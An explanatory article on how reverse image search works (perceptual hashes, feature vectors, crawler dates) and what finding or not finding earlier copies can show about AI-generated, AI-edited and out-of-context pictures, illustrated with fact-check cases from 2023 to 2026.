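# Can reverse image search verify AI-generated pictures? What tracing earlier copies and out-of-context detection can and cannot show

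## How does reverse image search find earlier copies of a picture?

Reverse image search is web search with a picture as the query. The user uploads an image or pastes its web address, and the search engine returns pages that contain copies of the picture, or pictures that look like it. A Toronto company opened TinEye, one of the earliest such services, in 2008. Google, Microsoft's Bing, the Russian engine Yandex and the Chinese engine Baidu offer the same function. People use it to find products, identify plants and catch unlicensed uses of their photographs. Fact-checkers use it to look for an earlier copy, meaning the same picture or a version of it published before the post they are checking.

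That use developed in response to one kind of deception, posting a real photograph of an old flood or war as if it were current. Image generators, programs that make photorealistic pictures from a written description, now also produce pictures of events that never happened.

### Two questions about one picture

A checker can ask whether a picture came from a camera, a generator or both (the origin question) and whether it shows what its caption or poster claims (the context question).

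Whether a picture is AI-generated and whether it misleads people are separate questions. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) shows 138 AI-generated pictures made for the paper beside 42 real photographs, and anyone who reads the labels will know which are which. One of the real photographs shows a Ukrainian serviceman in a street in Lukyanivka, in the Kyiv region, in March 2022. Anyone could mislead people by reposting it with a caption saying it shows another war.

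| | True caption | False caption |
|---|---|---|
| From a camera | The serviceman, with the right place and date | The same photograph, posted as a scene from another war |
| From a generator | A portrait in the guide by Kamali and colleagues, labelled as generated | A generated explosion, posted as this morning's news |

Misleading pictures come in three main kinds, and *From Verification to Amplification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides them in roughly the same way. An out-of-context image is an unaltered picture with a false account of who, what, where or when it shows. An AI-generated image comes wholly from an image generator. A manipulated image is one that someone has edited to mislead. If they used a generator to alter or add part of a real photograph, the result is an AI-edited image, which comes from both a camera and a generator. A picture can also belong to more than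 one kind. For example, an artist may openly post a generated picture as art, and someone else may later present it as news.

Kamali and colleagues catalogue the merged fingers and impossible shadows that image generators leave behind, but they warn that the pixels are often not enough to establish where a picture came from. A reverse image search can help by supplying evidence from outside the picture.

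### From the crawl to the results page

A reverse image search engine compares a picture with an index built beforehand, not with the live web. To build the index, a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, downloads pictures and records the address of each page where they appear. The engine then computes and stores a compact description of each picture. When a user submits a picture, the engine computes the same kind of description for it, finds the most similar stored descriptions, and ranks the results for display.

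Companies publish little about how their search engines match pictures. One exception is *Web-Scale Responsive Visual Search at Bing* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2018), which describes a Microsoft system that had tens of billions of pictures in its index and responded in under 200 milliseconds. Bing has presumably changed a good deal since then, but it still has to deal with the problem of scale. An engine cannot compare the query in full with every entry in an index that large, so the engineers built a series of filters that starts with quick comparisons and moves to ones that take more computation.

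The first filter reduces each picture to a small set of "visual words", labels for recurring visual patterns, and keeps only the indexed pictures that share words with the query. This cuts billions of candidates to several million within a few milliseconds. The search then uses a neural network's description of each picture, compressed in one example from 8 kilobytes to 25 bytes, to cut the millions to thousands. The ranking program fully compares only those thousands with the query, using several networks' descriptions along with colours, faces, detected objects, the text on the page and users' past clicks.

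A fact-checker can therefore miss earlier copies in two ways. If the crude first filter drops a copy, the later stages cannot recover it, even if they would have recognised it. The last step before display also removes duplicates "as needed". The paper's examples are sunglasses and kitchen decoration, and a shopper has no use for many copies of the same photograph, but a fact-checker may want all of them, with their dates.

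### A fingerprint of 64 bits

The simplest compact description of a picture is a perceptual hash, or fingerprint, a short string of bits that is the same, or nearly the same, for pictures that look the same. An ordinary cryptographic hash, by contrast, changes completely when one bit of the file changes, so it can't match a picture to a copy that a social network has recompressed.

A widely used perceptual hash, pHash, has 64 bits. The software shrinks the picture to a grey square, 32 pixels a side, and rewrites it as a sum of wave patterns running from coarse to fine (a discrete cosine transform). It keeps only the 64 coarsest patterns, which discards the fine detail that compression damages. It then writes a 1 for each pattern whose strength is above the median and a 0 for each one below. PDQ, a similar hash from Facebook, applies the same median rule to a 16-by-16 grid of patterns, which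 gives 256 bits (*PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, 2019).

To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their hashes differ. This count is the Hamming distance:

$$d(a,b)=\sum_{i=1}^{64}|a_i-b_i|$$

Take three invented hashes, written in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits:

| Picture | Hash | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | d1c6 8f3a 2b70 659c | 0 |
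| Recompressed copy | d1c6 8f3a 2b31 659c | 2 |
| Unrelated picture | b298 f5ab e438 d0b4 | 32 |

The recompressed copy differs by two bits, because a 7 (0111) has become a 3 (0011) and a 0 (0000) has become a 1 (0001). The unrelated picture differs in half of all bits, as expected by chance.

Real photographs behave much like this. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, altered 250,000 photographs from Flickr in several ways and measured how far each hash moved. They also compared about 50 million random pairs. Converted to bits out of 64, their averages for pHash are:

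| Change to the picture | Average distance in bits |
|---|---|
| Enlarged to 150% | 0.1 |
| Recompressed at 30% quality | 0.3 |
| Reduced to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 1.6 |
| Logo and text added in a corner | 7.9 |
| 5% cropped from each side | 10.8 |
| 30-pixel black border added | 17.0 |
| Mirrored | 31.4 |
| A different photograph altogether | 31.4 |

Heavy recompression left 84% of the hashes unchanged, but the hash of a mirrored copy differs from the original's as much as the hash of an unrelated picture does.

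Someone then has to choose a threshold below which two pictures count as the same. Jones and Oyen (2022), in *Abstract Images Have Different Levels of Retrievability Per Reverse Image Search Engine*, used 5 bits. If the hashes of unrelated pictures were pure coin flips, the chance that two of them fall within 5 bits of each other would be

$$P(d\le 5)=\frac{1}{2^{64}}\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{64}{k}\approx 4.5\times10^{-13}$$

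In an index of 50 billion pictures, that comes to a negligible 0.02 or so accidental matches per query. But a 5-bit threshold misses the typical cropped copy, whose hash differs from the original's by nearly 11 bits. With an 11-bit threshold, the same calculation gives each unrelated picture a chance of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ of matching, or some 2,500 accidental matches per query from the same index. The real number would probably be higher, because the hashes of different photographs resemble each other more than random bits do. The closest of the random pairs that McKeown and Buchanan drew differed by only 6 bits, and random bits would produce a pair that close about once in 4,000 samples of that size.

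A longer hash makes false matches between unrelated pictures less likely, though it can still miss cropped copies. Two random pictures differ in about 128 of PDQ's 256 bits, and its developers treat a difference of 30 or fewer as a confident match, according to *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*. But McKeown and Buchanan found that a 5% crop changed about 83 bits of a PDQ hash on average, far outside that limit. The same crop changed only about 6 of the 96 bits in NeuralHash, which Apple derived from a neural network.

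### Feature vectors and lookalikes

Web-scale search engines rely heavily on trained neural networks. The network converts each picture into a feature vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers rather than a string of bits. Two pictures count as similar when their vectors are close together.

What "close" means depends on the training. For one of the Bing networks, as Hu and colleagues describe it, human labellers looked at a query picture and two others and said which of the two was more similar to it. Training then adjusted the network *f* to make this quantity small:

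$$L=\sum\left(|f(q)-f(p)|^2-|f(q)-f(n)|^2+m\right)_+$$

Here *q* is the query, *p* is the picture that labellers found more similar to it, *n* is the one they found less similar, and *m* is a margin. The plus sign means that a negative value in the brackets counts as zero, so the penalty is zero once *p* is closer to the query than *n* is by at least the margin. The formula doesn't distinguish copies from other similar pictures, so a crop of the same photograph should end up near the query, and so should a photograph of the same bridge taken in a different year.

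Feature vectors therefore tolerate more changes to a picture than hashes do, but they are less specific. They can match a copy after changes that would stop a 64-bit hash from matching, but a search that uses them also returns results when no copy exists. Given a generated picture of a burning bridge, an engine that ranks by nearness will return photographs of bridges and fires, because those are the closest pictures in its index.

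Google's tool puts the two sorts of result on separate pages. Lin and colleagues explain that "Exact matches" lists pictures identical or nearly identical to the query, while "Visual matches" lists pictures with similar visual features. In June 2022, Jones and Oyen submitted 380 pictures from Wikimedia Commons, the media library behind Wikipedia, to four engines. For photographs, the top entry in Google's list of pages containing the picture was the same picture about 82% of the time, compared with 83% for Yandex. Google's figure fell to 37% for diagrams, so someone checking a map or chart should expect less success. In Google's list of similar pictures, the share of true copies stayed below 15% for every category.

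### Google and TinEye in 2026

Google's current image search, Google Lens, does more than find copies of a picture. According to Google's help page, results can include an AI-written overview, search results for objects in the picture, similar pictures, and websites with the picture or one like it. Google says that Lens may rank results using words and other metadata from the site that hosts an image, as well as the picture itself.

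Google has added a language model on top of this system. In AI Mode, Google's conversational search, the Gemini model analyses the picture together with the user's question, chooses which searches to run, sends out several at once and writes a single answer from the results. *Ask a Techspert* (McHugh-Johnson, 2026) quotes a Google engineering director who likens the underlying search system to a "library" of billions of web results. The model's role keeps growing, and *Google Images Results With Lens To AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Lens button in Google's image results began to lead into an AI Overview or AI Mode follow-up. Users can still open the tab that lists copies of a picture, but it is no longer the first option they see.

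TinEye searches more narrowly. It computes a fingerprint of the query picture and compares it with the fingerprints in its own index, ignoring file names and metadata. TinEye says that it finds cropped, edited or resized copies but does not typically return different pictures of the same subject. The company does not publish its algorithm, but its ability to match parts of pictures suggests a more robust method than a single hash of the whole frame. Users can sort results by "most changed" or "oldest", and can use a TinEye tool that aligns a match with the query to show the differences. In its own comparison of the two services, which is not neutral, TinEye acknowledges that Google's index is larger but claims that TinEye returns fewer false matches and keeps old results. Free users are limited to 100 searches a day and 300 a week, according to the toolkit of the investigative group Bellingcat.

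Both services attach dates to pictures, and the dates are easy to misread. TinEye's "first found on" date is the day its crawler first found the picture. TinEye gives the example of a photograph from 21 July 2008 whose oldest match dates from 31 October 2009, more than fifteen months later. Sorting by "oldest" therefore puts the first copy crawled at the top, which may not be the first copy published. In *Can I sort my results?*, TinEye says it does not know when a picture first appeared on a page.

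Google's "About this image" panel estimates when Google first encountered the image "or visually similar images", according to Google's *Learn more about an image*, so the date may belong to another version of the picture or, possibly, to a lookalike. A checker has to open the old page to see whether the picture is there. If it is, and the date is accurate, the picture existed by that day.

### What the index misses

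Recall is the share of existing copies that a search returns. It falls when the engine fails to match a copy in its index or never indexed the copy at all.

In McKeown and Buchanan's measurements, mirroring hurt hash matching most, followed by borders, then crops and overlaid text. A screenshot of a social media post can combine several of these changes. The phone's interface surrounds the picture like a border, the app may have trimmed its edges, and a user name or caption may run across it. A checker can undo some of this by cropping the screenshot down to the picture and running a second search with the picture flipped, but cannot restore what an earlier poster cut away. McKeown and Buchanan suggest that software should correct for mirroring and borders before it computes the hash.

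Reverse image search cannot find a copy that its crawler never reached. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, notes that public reverse image search covers only websites that are openly available and allow indexing. That leaves out private accounts, closed groups and messaging apps, where a false picture may circulate for days before it appears publicly. TinEye likewise warns that a picture without matches may still be on social media or on pages that its crawler has not discovered. By default, TinEye also hides results that it has detected are no longer online. Users must tick a box to see them, although a deleted page may be the original source. Crawling takes time, so a picture that is an hour old may not be in any index yet.

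Engines also return different results for pictures that have been public for years. In September 2026, the analyst Jacob Hunter ran a photograph of Donetsk, in eastern Ukraine, through several tools in Australia. Google Lens returned no exact matches, with a note that the picture might be unique or not yet widely shared, while Google's AI Mode gave a confident but wrong location. Yandex found the same file in three sizes on multiple websites. *No Exact Matches Found* (Hunter, 2026) concludes that each result is "one engine, on one index, in one search mode". Hunter tested only one photograph in one country, but Jones and Oyen's earlier, larger test also found differences between engines. They ran 399 queries, all with pictures from a site that the four engines index well, and obtained lists of pages containing the picture for 377 from Yandex, 331 from Google, 230 from Bing and 194 from Baidu.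 Their scraping programs may account for part of the gap.

So the search did not justify Google's suggestion that Hunter's picture might be unique. TinEye is more careful when it finds no match, telling users that its index contains no match and that copies may still exist elsewhere.

Even an index of every page ever published would not show whether a picture was AI-generated, because reverse image search compares the picture with indexed images and does not examine how it was made. Hashing shrinks a generated picture to a grey square and converts it to 64 bits exactly as it does a photograph, and the distance between two hashes does not indicate whether a camera took either picture. The matching also does not assess whether a picture and its caption agree, as Lin and colleagues note. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's systems do not explicitly differentiate real photographs from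 generated pictures for image results in AI Mode. Google does show a note on how an image was made where one exists, but the note comes from metadata attached to the image, which Google warns that editing tools can change. Matches show that a picture has circulated, so a generated picture that thousands of accounts have copied onto open websites can fill a page with exact matches, while a genuine photograph that a witness posted an hour ago may return none.

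## What does an earlier copy prove, and what does finding none prove?

A dated earlier copy shows only that the picture existed by that date. To learn more, a checker has to compare that date with another, such as the date of the event in the caption or the date when image generators became able to make such a picture.

### Comparing the dates

Social media users posted a picture of an enormous crowd as a scene from the Unite the Kingdom march of 16 May 2026. According to *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* (2026), a fact check by the British charity Full Fact, the picture had been online since at least February, so it can't show the march. The February date also rules out other users' claim that it showed a Shakira concert in Brazil on 2 May.

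This reasoning holds whether the picture came from a camera or a generator, because a picture that existed in February can't record an event in May. It therefore can't show how the picture was made. Full Fact checked that separately and found that the picture contained SynthID, Google's watermark, so someone had made or edited it with Google's AI tools.

An earlier copy bears on origin only if it is old enough. No program in 2009 could produce a photorealistic scene from a written description, so a copy that reliably dates from 2009 is strong evidence that the picture did not come from a generator. The cut-off spans several years and depends on the subject. The word "deepfake" appeared in late 2017, for face swaps made with neural networks, and text-to-image programs reached the public in 2022. *AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 135,838 fact checks and found that AI-generated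 content was rare in them until spring 2023. A copy from 2015 therefore rules out AI generation for almost any picture, while a copy from 2019 is stronger evidence against it for a picture of a crowded street than for one of a single face.

Even a very old copy of a picture may be doctored. Dufour and colleagues include a 1937 photograph of Stalin from which retouchers later airbrushed Nikolai Yezhov, an associate who had fallen from favour, and "Tourist Guy", a 1997 photograph to which a joker added an airliner. A 2005 copy of either fake would show that no image generator produced it, but a checker who stopped there would miss the forgery.

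A copy from after 2022 does not by itself establish a picture's origin. Full Fact's *Image supposedly showing Donald Trump and Jeffrey Epstein on private jet* examines a picture that has been online since at least May 2023. The picture is probably AI-generated, since Epstein appears to have three legs. Tracing it was still useful because the older copies are sharper, which makes a glossy sheen and a warped face in the background easier to see.

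Sometimes the earlier copy differs from the picture in question. In September 2026, a picture of Alice Weidel, leader of the German party AfD, circulated in which a microphone seemed to cast a moustache-shaped shadow on her upper lip. *ALTERED Image Shows Shadow Mustache On AfD Leader Alice Weidel* (2026), a check by the American fact-checking site Lead Stories, compares it with the original photograph from 2016, which has the microphone but no shadow. If two versions agree in every other detail, someone has altered one of them. The comparison alone does not show which, because someone could have removed a shadow in 2016 as easily as they could add one with a generator now.

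The Weidel picture without the shadow is probably the original because it appeared ten years earlier, but the older copy is not always the authentic one. The airbrushed photograph of Stalin was the official version, so a search could easily find a copy of it older than any online copy of the untouched photograph. The photographer's file or an agency's record is better evidence of which version came first. A checker should also make sure that the two pictures are not separate frames taken a moment apart, because a shadow can move between frames without any editing.

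### When the search finds nothing

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much finding no earlier copy should change a checker's mind. In an invented example, a fact-checking desk receives 1,000 pictures, of which 500 are recycled photographs, 300 are new photographs and 200 are new generated images. The search finds no earlier copy for 20% of the recycled photographs, because the index has gaps. It also finds none for 95% of the new pictures, both photographs and generated images. The other 5% are mistakes, such as a lookalike that the checker took for a copy, because a new picture has no earlier copy to find.

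| | Pictures received | Search finds nothing | Share after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycled photographs | 500 | 100 | 17% |
| New photographs | 300 | 285 | 50% |
| New generated images | 200 | 190 | 33% |
| Total | 1,000 | 575 | 100% |

With *G* for a generated image and *E* for an empty search, the calculation is

$$P(G\mid E)=\frac{0.95\times 0.20}{0.20\times 0.50+0.95\times 0.30+0.95\times 0.20}=\frac{0.19}{0.575}\approx 0.33$$

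The probability that the picture is generated has risen from 20% to 33%, and it is tempting to treat that as evidence of fabrication. But the probability of a new photograph has risen by the same factor, from 30% to 50%. With *N* for a new photograph, the odds between the two are

$$\frac{P(G\mid E)}{P(N\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid G)}{P(E\mid N)}\times\frac{P(G)}{P(N)}=\frac{0.95}{0.95}\times\frac{0.20}{0.30}=\frac{2}{3}$$

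The empty search made recycling much less likely, and it raised the probability of a new photograph and of a newly generated image by the same factor. The ratio therefore stayed at two generated images for every three new photographs. The search could not separate the two because neither kind of picture has earlier copies on the web.

A better index would not help much with this. If the search found every recycled photograph, an empty result would raise the generated share to only 40%, or two generated pictures for every three new photographs. If it missed 60% of the recycled ones, the share would rise to only about 25%. Finding an earlier copy, however, is strong evidence of reuse. In the original example, 94% of the pictures for which the search finds one are recycled photographs.

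The starting percentages are not estimates. Dufour and colleagues found that false context was the most common kind of image manipulation in fact checks up to November 2023, but the mix has probably changed since then. The example also leaves out recycled generated images, like the crowd picture from February 2026. For those, a match shows that the picture was reused but not how it was made.

In July 2026, the office of Mitch McConnell, a Republican senator from Kentucky, released a photograph of him with his wife in a rehabilitation facility. Some social media users said the picture dated from his 2023 hospital stay, and others said it was AI-generated. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, found no evidence that the picture had been online before 12 July, the day of its release. This counts against the claim that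 the photograph was from 2023, but it has no bearing on whether it was AI-generated, because a newly generated image would have had no earlier copies either.

To address the accusation that the picture was AI-generated, McCullough consulted two forensic experts, who found no sign that it was. McCullough also ran it through tools from OpenAI and Google, which detected no signals from those companies' generators. The newspaper in McConnell's hand appeared to be that day's *Washington Post*. If the newspaper wasn't edited in, the photograph cannot be older than that edition. A detail like this gives the earliest date a picture could have been made, while an earlier copy gives the latest.

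Without such further evidence, fact-checkers have to hedge. Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* (2025) says the charity often calls a picture "likely" or "almost certainly" AI-generated because absolute proof isn't possible.

### When an empty search counts for more

Finding no earlier copy makes a picture more likely to be generated if a real photograph would probably have left traces. In June 2026, X users shared a picture of a Bengali woman carrying a British merchant on her back, supposedly from 1903. Lead Stories (2026) found no copy from before that month. A striking photograph that old would have had decades to appear in books, archives and history websites, so its absence is suspicious.

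Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a search finds nothing for 30% of genuine photographs of that age and for 95% of new generated images. An empty result multiplies the odds that the image was generated by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, so a checker who started at even odds should now put the probability at 76%. This is useful evidence but well short of proof, because families and archives are still digitising prints that have never been online. Lead Stories had better evidence in this case, including malformed hands and a SynthID watermark, which OpenAI's verification tool detected.

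How much it proves to find no earlier copy depends on how long the picture is supposed to have been public, which can be much shorter than the age of the scene. A picture of Donald Trump and Jeffrey Epstein with children had a handwritten date of 7 July 1997, but the people sharing it said it came from government files released on 30 January 2026. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Donald Trump And Jeffrey Epstein With Young Girls* (2026) reports that a Google Lens search found no copies from before the release date. That result would be expected whether the picture was a genuine photograph just out of the files or a fake made to coincide with their release. The document named in a Facebook post was more telling, because it was available on the Justice Department's website and did not contain the picture.

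### Errors in dating

All of these inferences depend on the date of the copy. A checker who dates it too late loses evidence, while one who dates it too early may accept a fake as genuine or wrongly reject a true caption.

Search engines tend to make pictures seem newer than they are, because they often miss the first copy. TinEye, for example, does not usually index images from social media. Original pages also disappear. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) re-examined 5.4 million web addresses that the Pew Research Center had sampled from the years 2013 to 2023. About a quarter no longer worked. The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved pages, had copies of many of these, but about one address in ten was still lost.

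A crawler's date can therefore prove that a picture is old, but not that it is new. A crawler cannot download a picture before it exists, so a picture that TinEye first crawled years ago cannot show this week's news. A picture first crawled this week could be any age.

Dates on web pages are riskier. An article's date shows when it was published, but an editor may have replaced the picture since. In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) checked web pages cited in scholarly papers and found that the content of more than 75% had changed since they were cited. The rate for news photographs may be quite different, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a picture is as old as the page around it.

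The date shown on an archived web page may not be the date its pictures were saved. A web archive stores a page and its pictures as separate files, often at different times, and displays them together under the page's date. In *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented*, Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2015) found that at most 38.7% of the reassembled pages they examined were temporally coherent, meaning that their parts belonged together at the date displayed. Their earlier report, *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014), describes many pages whose parts were captured more than a year apart. A picture captured later than the page may still be the right one, since it may not have changed in the meantime, but a checker who wants to rely on it should look up the capture date of the image file itself.

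Some dates come from the person who posted the picture. Blogging software generally lets an author enter any publication date, and anyone can write "7/7/1997" on an image. Metadata that the camera stored in the file might show the real date, but social networks often strip or change it. Matthew Stamm, a forensics researcher at Drexel University, told McCullough that there is no ironclad way to verify when someone took a photograph once it has been shared online. Several old copies on unrelated sites are better evidence than one, if they did not all take their date from the same source.

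A checker can also find the correct date for the wrong picture. Google's first-seen date, or its "Early uses" list of much older pages, may be based on a similar picture rather than a copy. This mistake is easy to make with AI-generated history pictures. The Star's *Fake AI history photos cloud the past* (2024) mentions an AI-generated picture of the Wright brothers' plane without a propeller. A search for that picture would probably return real photographs of the plane, and anyone who mistook one for a copy would conclude that the fake was more than a century old.

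People made a similar mistake with McConnell. Getty Images has photographs from May 2023 of him in the Capitol, wearing the same red checked shirt under a suit jacket. X's chatbot Grok told users that the new photograph was "the exact same one" from his 2023 recovery, but McCullough found no dated picture to support this, and the new photograph did not appear to be a copy or an edit of the ones at Getty. Some users also pointed to a cropped version on the senator's website as the 2023 "original", but according to Stamm, it appeared to be a simple crop of the new photograph.

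Searching for a caption's text can mislead in the same way. Lead Stories found that the text accompanying the "1903" picture came from older posts about a different, real photograph. A checker who searched for the text would have found those posts and might have concluded that the picture was old too.

### Old photographs as a control group

Researchers use the same inference about age when they test software that detects AI-generated pictures. To measure how often a detector wrongly flags real pictures, they need pictures they know are real. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, treated 2,000 pictures uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr between 2004 and early 2014 as human-made. The paper gives no reason for the date range, but the dates make that label credible because nobody could have uploaded the output of a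 modern image generator in 2013.

The test needs that degree of certainty because one of the detectors wrongly flagged only one of the 2,000 Flickr pictures, and a single AI-generated image among them could have accounted for that error. The labels on the other half of the data are weaker. Ali took 2,000 AI-generated pictures from X and had no cryptographic proof of their origin, only the posters' statements about which generator they had used.

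However, the control pictures are all at least twelve years old, and phones now process photographs much more heavily than the cameras of 2013 did, so a detector's error rate on these pictures may not apply to recent photographs. Ali suggests repeating the work with newer human-made pictures, but their upload dates wouldn't guarantee that they were human-made. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, relied on the credibility of the publishing outlets to identify real photographs when it tested five detectors on 15 pictures of the US-Iran war in spring 2026. The detectors called these real photographs AI-generated 13.33% of the time.

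### Clearing a real photograph

A detector's mistake can give someone a pretext to dismiss a real photograph as AI-generated, and people also make that accusation without any software. Because fakes exist, a person confronted with genuine evidence can claim that it is AI-generated, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, cited by Ali, call the "liar's dividend". An earlier copy can disprove that claim if it matches the disputed picture and reliably dates from before generators could have produced it.

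In July 2025, an X user posted a photograph of Donald Trump and Jeffrey Epstein with a blonde woman, whom many people took to be Pam Bondi, the attorney general at the time. According to MEAWW's *Does photo really show Trump, Epstein, and Pam Bondi together?* (2025), many also questioned whether the picture was authentic. The entertainment and news site concluded that it was neither digitally altered nor AI-generated, because the original was on the photo agency Getty Images' website. Getty Images' *Donald Trump, Ingrid Seynhaeve And Jeffrey Epstein* gives the date of creation as 28 April 1997. Duke (2025), in *Photo Does NOT Show Pam Bondi With Donald Trump And Jeffrey Epstein*, adds that Sonia Moskowitz took it at a Victoria's Secret party in New York.

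The photograph is from 1997, but MEAWW reports that Getty uploaded it to its website on 20 May 2024. The caption supports this upload date, since it calls Trump an "ex-president", which he was only between January 2021 and January 2025. Image generators were in wide use by May 2024, so if the upload is the earliest copy on the web, its date alone can't show that the picture wasn't AI-generated. Getty's record is good evidence that it wasn't, because it lists the date of creation separately from the upload date and credits a named photographer, but relying on it means trusting Getty. A copy in a magazine printed in 1997 would show that the picture predates AI image generators without relying on Getty's record.

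The same record also shows that the woman is Ingrid Seynhaeve, a Belgian model, so the post paired a real photograph with a false caption.

Tracing an image to a museum piece leaves less room for doubt. In May 2026, an anonymous artist posted a cropped image of one of Monet's *Water Lilies* on X, and commenters confidently criticized it as an AI-generated imitation, one of them in more than 700 words. Fortune (2026) reports that Monet painted it around 1915 and that it hangs in the Neue Pinakothek, a museum in Munich. Once someone identifies the painting, its age rules out AI generation.

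Searching for earlier copies doesn't help verify a new photograph, which has none. In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that a picture of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit was AI-generated (Michigan Public, *Why false claims that a picture of a Kamala Harris rally*, 2024). Lead Stories (2024) tested the picture with detection software, but its more persuasive evidence was independent footage of the rally, including a live *Detroit Free Press* broadcast that showed a dense crowd waiting for Harris's plane. A public rally produces many such recordings. McConnell's office, by contrast, was the only source for the photograph in the rehabilitation facility, so there was no independent picture to compare it with, and verification depended more on forensic analysis.

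## When does tracing expose a generated or AI-edited picture?

Unlike a new photograph, a new fake often has a source or an earlier copy on the web. People who make pictures with image generators like to share them, and people who edit real photographs often start from published ones. A search that finds the maker's post or the unedited photograph can expose the fake.

In *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI detectors that uses 600 AI images and 638 real photographs, reviewers accept that a picture is AI-generated or AI-edited only if a disclosure, an original photograph, a generation mark or an investigation proves it for that particular image. Checkers also need to confirm which image a page refers to. Articles that debunk a fake often print the genuine photograph beside it, so a search for the genuine one can lead to a page with "fake" in its headline.

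### The trail ends at the maker

In October 2025, many people in the Philippines wanted to know where Elizaldy "Zaldy" Co was. The politician had recently resigned from the House of Representatives amid allegations of corruption in flood-control projects. On 6 October, Facebook users began posting two pictures that seemed to show him on a street in Portugal, reaching out to block the camera.

According to *FACT CHECK* (2025), a reverse image search by the Philippine fact-checking organisation VERA Files led to a Facebook group called AI Prompt Party, where a user had posted the pictures on 3 October with the full prompt, the written instructions for the generator. The prompt asked for a "hyper-realistic candid photo" of the man in an uploaded photograph and specified the blur of a phone camera. When VERA Files gave the prompt to Google's Gemini, the result was very similar.

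This earlier copy was far too recent for its date to help establish the picture's origin, but the page around it provided useful evidence. Rerunning the prompt showed only that it could produce such a picture, not that it had produced this one. Someone who wanted to discredit a real photograph could write a prompt to match it. But the user shared this prompt three days before the pictures caused an uproar, when there was little reason to falsely claim to have generated them.

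AFP, the French news agency, traced the picture to a web developer in the Philippines, who said he had made it "for fun" with Nano Banana, Gemini's image generator (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025, *AI's blind spot*). AFP also determined that the picture came from Google's AI, although Google's AI Mode had described it to users as authentic. Shocked by the number of shares, the developer had added the words "AI generated" to his post, but this did not label the copies. VERA Files counted at least three users who had posted the pictures without a disclaimer and had collected more than 85,000 reactions between them. A reader who saw one of those posts would have had to trace the picture back to his post to find the label.

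An early example of the same kind of trail involves the picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, which fooled many people in March 2023. *Image of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat*, a check by the Seattle television station KING 5, traced it to a 24 March post in a Reddit forum for pictures made with Midjourney, another image generator. The station called this the picture's first appearance online, but according to TheWrap's *Creator of Viral Pope Photo in Puffer Jacket Was Tripping on Mushrooms*, it first appeared on Facebook. The mistake did not affect the verdict, because a post in a Midjourney forum is good evidence of a picture's origin even if earlier copies exist. Missing the first copy can, however, undermine an argument based on dates.

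Such evidence can disappear quickly. Within about three days, Reddit suspended the account that posted the Pope picture, and KING 5 used archived copies of the account to work out when the suspension happened.

The first post doesn't always disclose that a picture is AI-generated. In August 2023, people shared a picture of the Pope facing an enormous crowd in Lisbon. Full Fact's *Viral image of Pope Francis addressing crowds is AI generated* (2023) traces it to a post on X whose author claimed to have got "a close up of the pope". A checker who found only that post could have taken the poster for an eyewitness. The account later said that the picture was "100% AI" and, according to AFP, shared its other attempts at making it. Those attempts are better evidence than the statement, because someone who had copied the picture would be unlikely to have them.

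### The trail ends at the unaltered photograph

On 12 April 2026, Sarah Pochin, a Reform UK member of the British parliament, posted a photograph of herself campaigning with local supporters, who appear to be white. Within hours, people were sharing a version in which the supporters appear to be Asian. Full Fact's *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online* (2026) compares the two pictures. It also reports that the altered version contains a SynthID watermark and nonsensical text on the leaflets, and that a party official confirmed it was fake.

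A SynthID result doesn't show which part of a picture someone changed, but comparing the fake with the original photograph in Pochin's own post shows that the campaigning was real and the supporters were fake. The earliest copy of the fake that Full Fact found came from an account that had also posted altered versions of two photographs by Lee Anderson, another Reform MP. In one of them, someone had changed the supporters and rewritten their sign to welcome "clueless voters".

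Pochin's photograph was easy to find because it was on the politician's own pages, but other originals belong to strangers. In early 2026, Facebook users shared a picture of Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, at the bedside of a child with cancer. Full Fact's *Picture of child with cancer edited to include Nigel Farage* (2026) reports that the right side of the picture matches a real photograph of an American boy with his father, down to the creases in the sheets. Full Fact then searched separately for the part showing Farage, and Google returned the note "Made with Google AI". But Full Fact could not say whether AI had generated the figure of Farage or only altered it, or whether someone had added it to the photograph by other means.

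The original can also be much older than the fake. After Viktor Orbán lost Hungary's election in April 2026, a picture circulated of the Fisherman's Bastion, a Budapest landmark, covered in graffiti and with African-looking street vendors in front of it. A Google reverse image search pointed to an original from April 2025, according to *Synthetic images of migrants in European capital stoke division online* by the Australian news agency AAP. The person who altered the picture kept the landmark, which presumably left enough of the photograph for Google to match.

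Finding two versions of a picture does not show which is the original, and people who want to mislead can exploit this. Before the June 2026 by-election in Makerfield, north-west England, a picture circulated of Reform campaigners beside a man whose banner said he would rather vote for Jimmy Savile, a notorious sex offender, than for Labour. In a nearly identical picture that followed, the banner showed the face of Reform's candidate. Anderson reposted this second version and called it "the original picture". For *Row over ‘Jimmy Savile’ banner images in Makerfield by-election* (2026), Full Fact consulted Siwei Lyu, a forensics expert at the University at Buffalo, who concluded that AI had replaced the banner in the version Anderson shared. The edit had also garbled a sign in a nearby window.

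Lyu found nothing wrong with the remaining picture, the Savile one, but Full Fact struggled to verify it directly because the Facebook account that seemed to have posted it no longer existed. The most convincing evidence came from a Reform councillor in the picture, who publicly apologised for posing next to the banner.

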